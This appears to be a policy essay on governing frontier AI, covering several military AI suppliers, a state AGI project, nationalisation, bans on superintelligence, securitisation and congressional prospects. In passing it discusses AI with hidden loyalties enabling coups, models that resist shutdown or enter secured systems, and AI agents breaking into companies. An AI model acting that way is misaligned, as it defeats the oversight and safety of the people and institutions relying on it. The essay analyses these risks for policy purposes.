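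Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given supplier has built a hidden loyalty into its AI. An army that buys everything from one supplier has a 10% chance that its whole force is disloyal. If it buys equally from four unconnected suppliers, the chance that more than half its force is disloyal falls to about 0.4%. But the chance that at least a quarter is disloyal rises to 34%, and a quarter might be enough for a coup. Using several suppliers therefore works only if the loyal machines would reliably fight the disloyal ones. Forethought also wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

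Forethought admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections. It hopes that powerful people will agree to them now, while none of them can be sure who would benefit from a coup. This is a good argument for senators or the second-placed company, but it may not persuade a sitting president or the leading company.

### A project run by the state

The government could instead build the most advanced AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue one. The features cover internal reporting, pauses, a board, audits, planning for foreign threats, technology for verifying international agreements, and limits on automated research.

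Any technical worker who thought a model was becoming dangerous could halt its training, much as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The technical team would also have to stop at fixed points, such as before training and before anyone used the finished model for research, and give the board evidence that it was safe to continue. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the team could proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to produce such evidence for very advanced models in time, so she expects the project would have to pause.

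Warnings would go to the president and the project's own auditors at the same time. The proposal is based on CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the time critical news took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A state project would have one clear advantage over private companies. It could set a level of danger at which it would stop and keep to it without worrying that a domestic competitor would carry on, though it would still have to worry about foreign competitors.

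These features would help a great deal against AI that its developers can't control, but less against the person in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority and the project to plan for an internal power grab. But a president might dismiss board members who got in his way. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for specified failings. A single project would also remove the competitors whose AI might expose or resist a plot. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

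### Buying or seizing the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and such partnerships "soft" nationalisation. He opposes both, arguing that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas to support, a choice he thinks is better left to competition, and that state control of communications technology has endangered free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

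If AI could soon overpower a government, slower progress would be welcome, so Thierer's argument about innovation would matter little. His concern for freedom is more relevant. In GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, the technology writer Vahan Roth points out that politicians can exempt themselves from laws and suspend liberties in an emergency, and that they rarely give up a new means of control. He expects them to use AI to score citizens, flag individuals as likely criminals and manufacture evidence against opponents.

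A minority stake would give the government less control and a reason to avoid regulating the company. If the Treasury owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, a pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the public $100 billion.

Ackerman, a journalist who writes about the security state, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He argues that a few rich men control a weapon of mass destruction and that taking it from them is a question of sovereignty. He says the public can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or committing fraud, and he doesn't trust them either way. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control.

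That law would be a poor tool for confiscation. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, it lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets it control the supply of materials, so the government might be able to reserve the necessary chips for a state project. These powers would give it great influence over the companies, but not ownership. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. To take the AI companies without compensation, a president would probably have to defy the courts, and a president willing to do that should not control them. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security agencies, and seizing it under a defence law would bring it closer to them.

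### Slowing down or banning superintelligence

A ban would avoid the question of who should control superintelligence. The bill that Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

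The ban's effect depends on whether a model must meet only one of these criteria or all of them. If one were enough, the ban might cover models already on sale, since AI already speeds up research at Anthropic and AI agents have broken into real companies. If a model had to meet them all, officials might have to wait until it had resisted a shutdown, which could be too late.

Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, would ban recursive self-improvement, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until safeguards are in place. Such a ban would directly address the acceleration of AI development, but enforcing it would require inspectors to see how companies use their internal models and decide how much help from AI is too much. Khanna's bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards,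 which would give engineers a good reason to refuse a chief executive's order to do either.

A ban protects very well against both dangers if the government has to obey it too. A ban that exempted the armed forces would leave the president with a legal monopoly on the most powerful AI. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from building models, so it would work much better with a treaty.

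### The case against treating AI as a security matter

Many of these measures treat AI as a matter of national security, an approach that critics call securitisation. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht criticises it in detail in *Locked Down*, although he expects securitisation to happen and accepts that the security risks are real. States have taken control of powerful military and surveillance technology before, and he thinks AI is easier to control than encryption, which the United States tried and failed to restrict. AI depends on large datacentres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A state with the best AI could also use it to monitor chips and detect anyone trying to catch up.

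Leicht doesn't think anyone is planning this. An official hears about one danger, such as hackers threatening small banks, and imposes a restriction. Critics get it softened, but part of it survives, and then the next danger appears. In 2026 the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, told OpenAI to delay a release, and put export controls on another Anthropic model, which took it off the market. Leicht thinks companies comply partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's June order on reviewing new models.

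The June order shows how a mild rule can become a strong one. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the order made the review voluntary. But Leicht notes that the NSA helps determine which models the review covers. He expects officials to discover that they can delay a release by taking longer over their tests, without formally forbidding it.

Leicht fears that control of frontier AI will pass to intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees. Once officials classify information about a model, only people with security clearances can discuss it, and the agencies can claim that nobody else knows enough to decide. METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their findings. Leicht would trust an intelligence agency much less to do the same work in secret.

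The Super Intelligence Force supports Leicht's prediction of state control. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* says that Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies a prominent role, and that they had already sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. However, the Accord leaves most of the work to the companies, and Trump opposes binding rules, so state control looks less certain than Leicht suggests.

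The post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes the best case for government control, which is that fewer developers would mean fewer chances for somebody to release a dangerous system or use one maliciously. The post also warns that government control could put power in dangerous hands and make the international race more hostile, and it leaves open which effect is larger.

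Whether merging AI developers into a single state project would reduce risk may depend on how many developers there are and how similar their mistakes would be. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. A single state project would be safer even if rivalry with another country raised its own risk to 20%. With only three developers, the original risk would be 14%, so merging them into that project would increase it. Real developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of merging them.

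Leicht accepts much of the case for government control but wants that control divided. He would keep civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, protect whistleblowers, and create an investigator that, like the board that investigates American air crashes, could demand evidence but not regulate. He also hopes independent evaluators will become so good that the government has little reason to move their work inside the NSA. This could work with an administration that would rather not do the job itself, but Leicht admits that it would not stop one determined to take control.

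Other critics say that alarm about superintelligence distracts from harm that AI is already doing. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI training, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones, such as the exploitation of workers. They have a point, because the alarm could give more influence to intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to care much about workers who lose jobs to AI and may themselves use the surveillance tools that Roth describes.

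Governments can work on frontier safety and AI's other problems at the same time. Crowell & Moring describes an agenda for the new Congress that includes jobs, civil rights and datacentre energy use as well as frontier safety. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, whistleblower protection would cover an engineer who reported a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and could also cover one who reported a biased policing system.

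### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the record of the outgoing Republican Congress, which declined to pass restrictions on AI. In September, the Senate blocked even a Republican senator's bill to require an emergency off switch.

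Trump opposes binding AI rules, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. His administration says too much regulation would weaken the United States against China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". Trump has also praised AI companies for policing themselves and written that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches on offer, as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports.

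The most serious argument against restrictions is that a country that paused AI development for a long time could lose its lead to China. But requiring developers to report break-ins would barely slow them down, and requiring them to protect model weights from theft would help preserve the lead. Being first also would not protect a country from a system that nobody can control.

Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. The table shows how many Republicans would have to join them if every Democrat agreed and every member voted.

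| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |

Democrats could probably win over four Republican senators, since several, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, already favour stricter rules. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and more than a fifth of those in the House. Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, their ideas range from government safety standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those banks have.

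Wiblin describes four things Congress can do despite the veto. It can pass measures that already have wide support, such as requiring better protection for model weights. It can add provisions to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it opposes, and both houses can make company staff answer questions under oath. The defence bill is a promising route because Congress has overridden a veto of one before, within ten days of Trump rejecting it in December 2020.

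Congress would probably start with hearings. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Wiblin would ask companies which models they are training and whether they have hidden any embarrassing safety tests. Their answers would give Congress much of the information it lacks about internal models without giving the president any new power.

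Juan Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto is useful because it could lead to lighter rules that deal with the main concerns without holding back innovation. Wiblin thinks rules that could survive a veto today would be too weak. He wants to slow development while AI is around human level, so that companies have time to test their models and check their work. But Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and Wiblin thinks companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027.

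Wiblin expects Congress to override Trump, or Trump to change his mind, only after another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. He thinks the public would then demand a ban on superintelligence. Leicht warns that laws passed in a panic often give more power to the executive, as did the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both want work on legislation to start now. Lawmakers who write a bill before a disaster have time to include court review, deadlines and reports to Congress, which they might leave out in the weeks afterwards.
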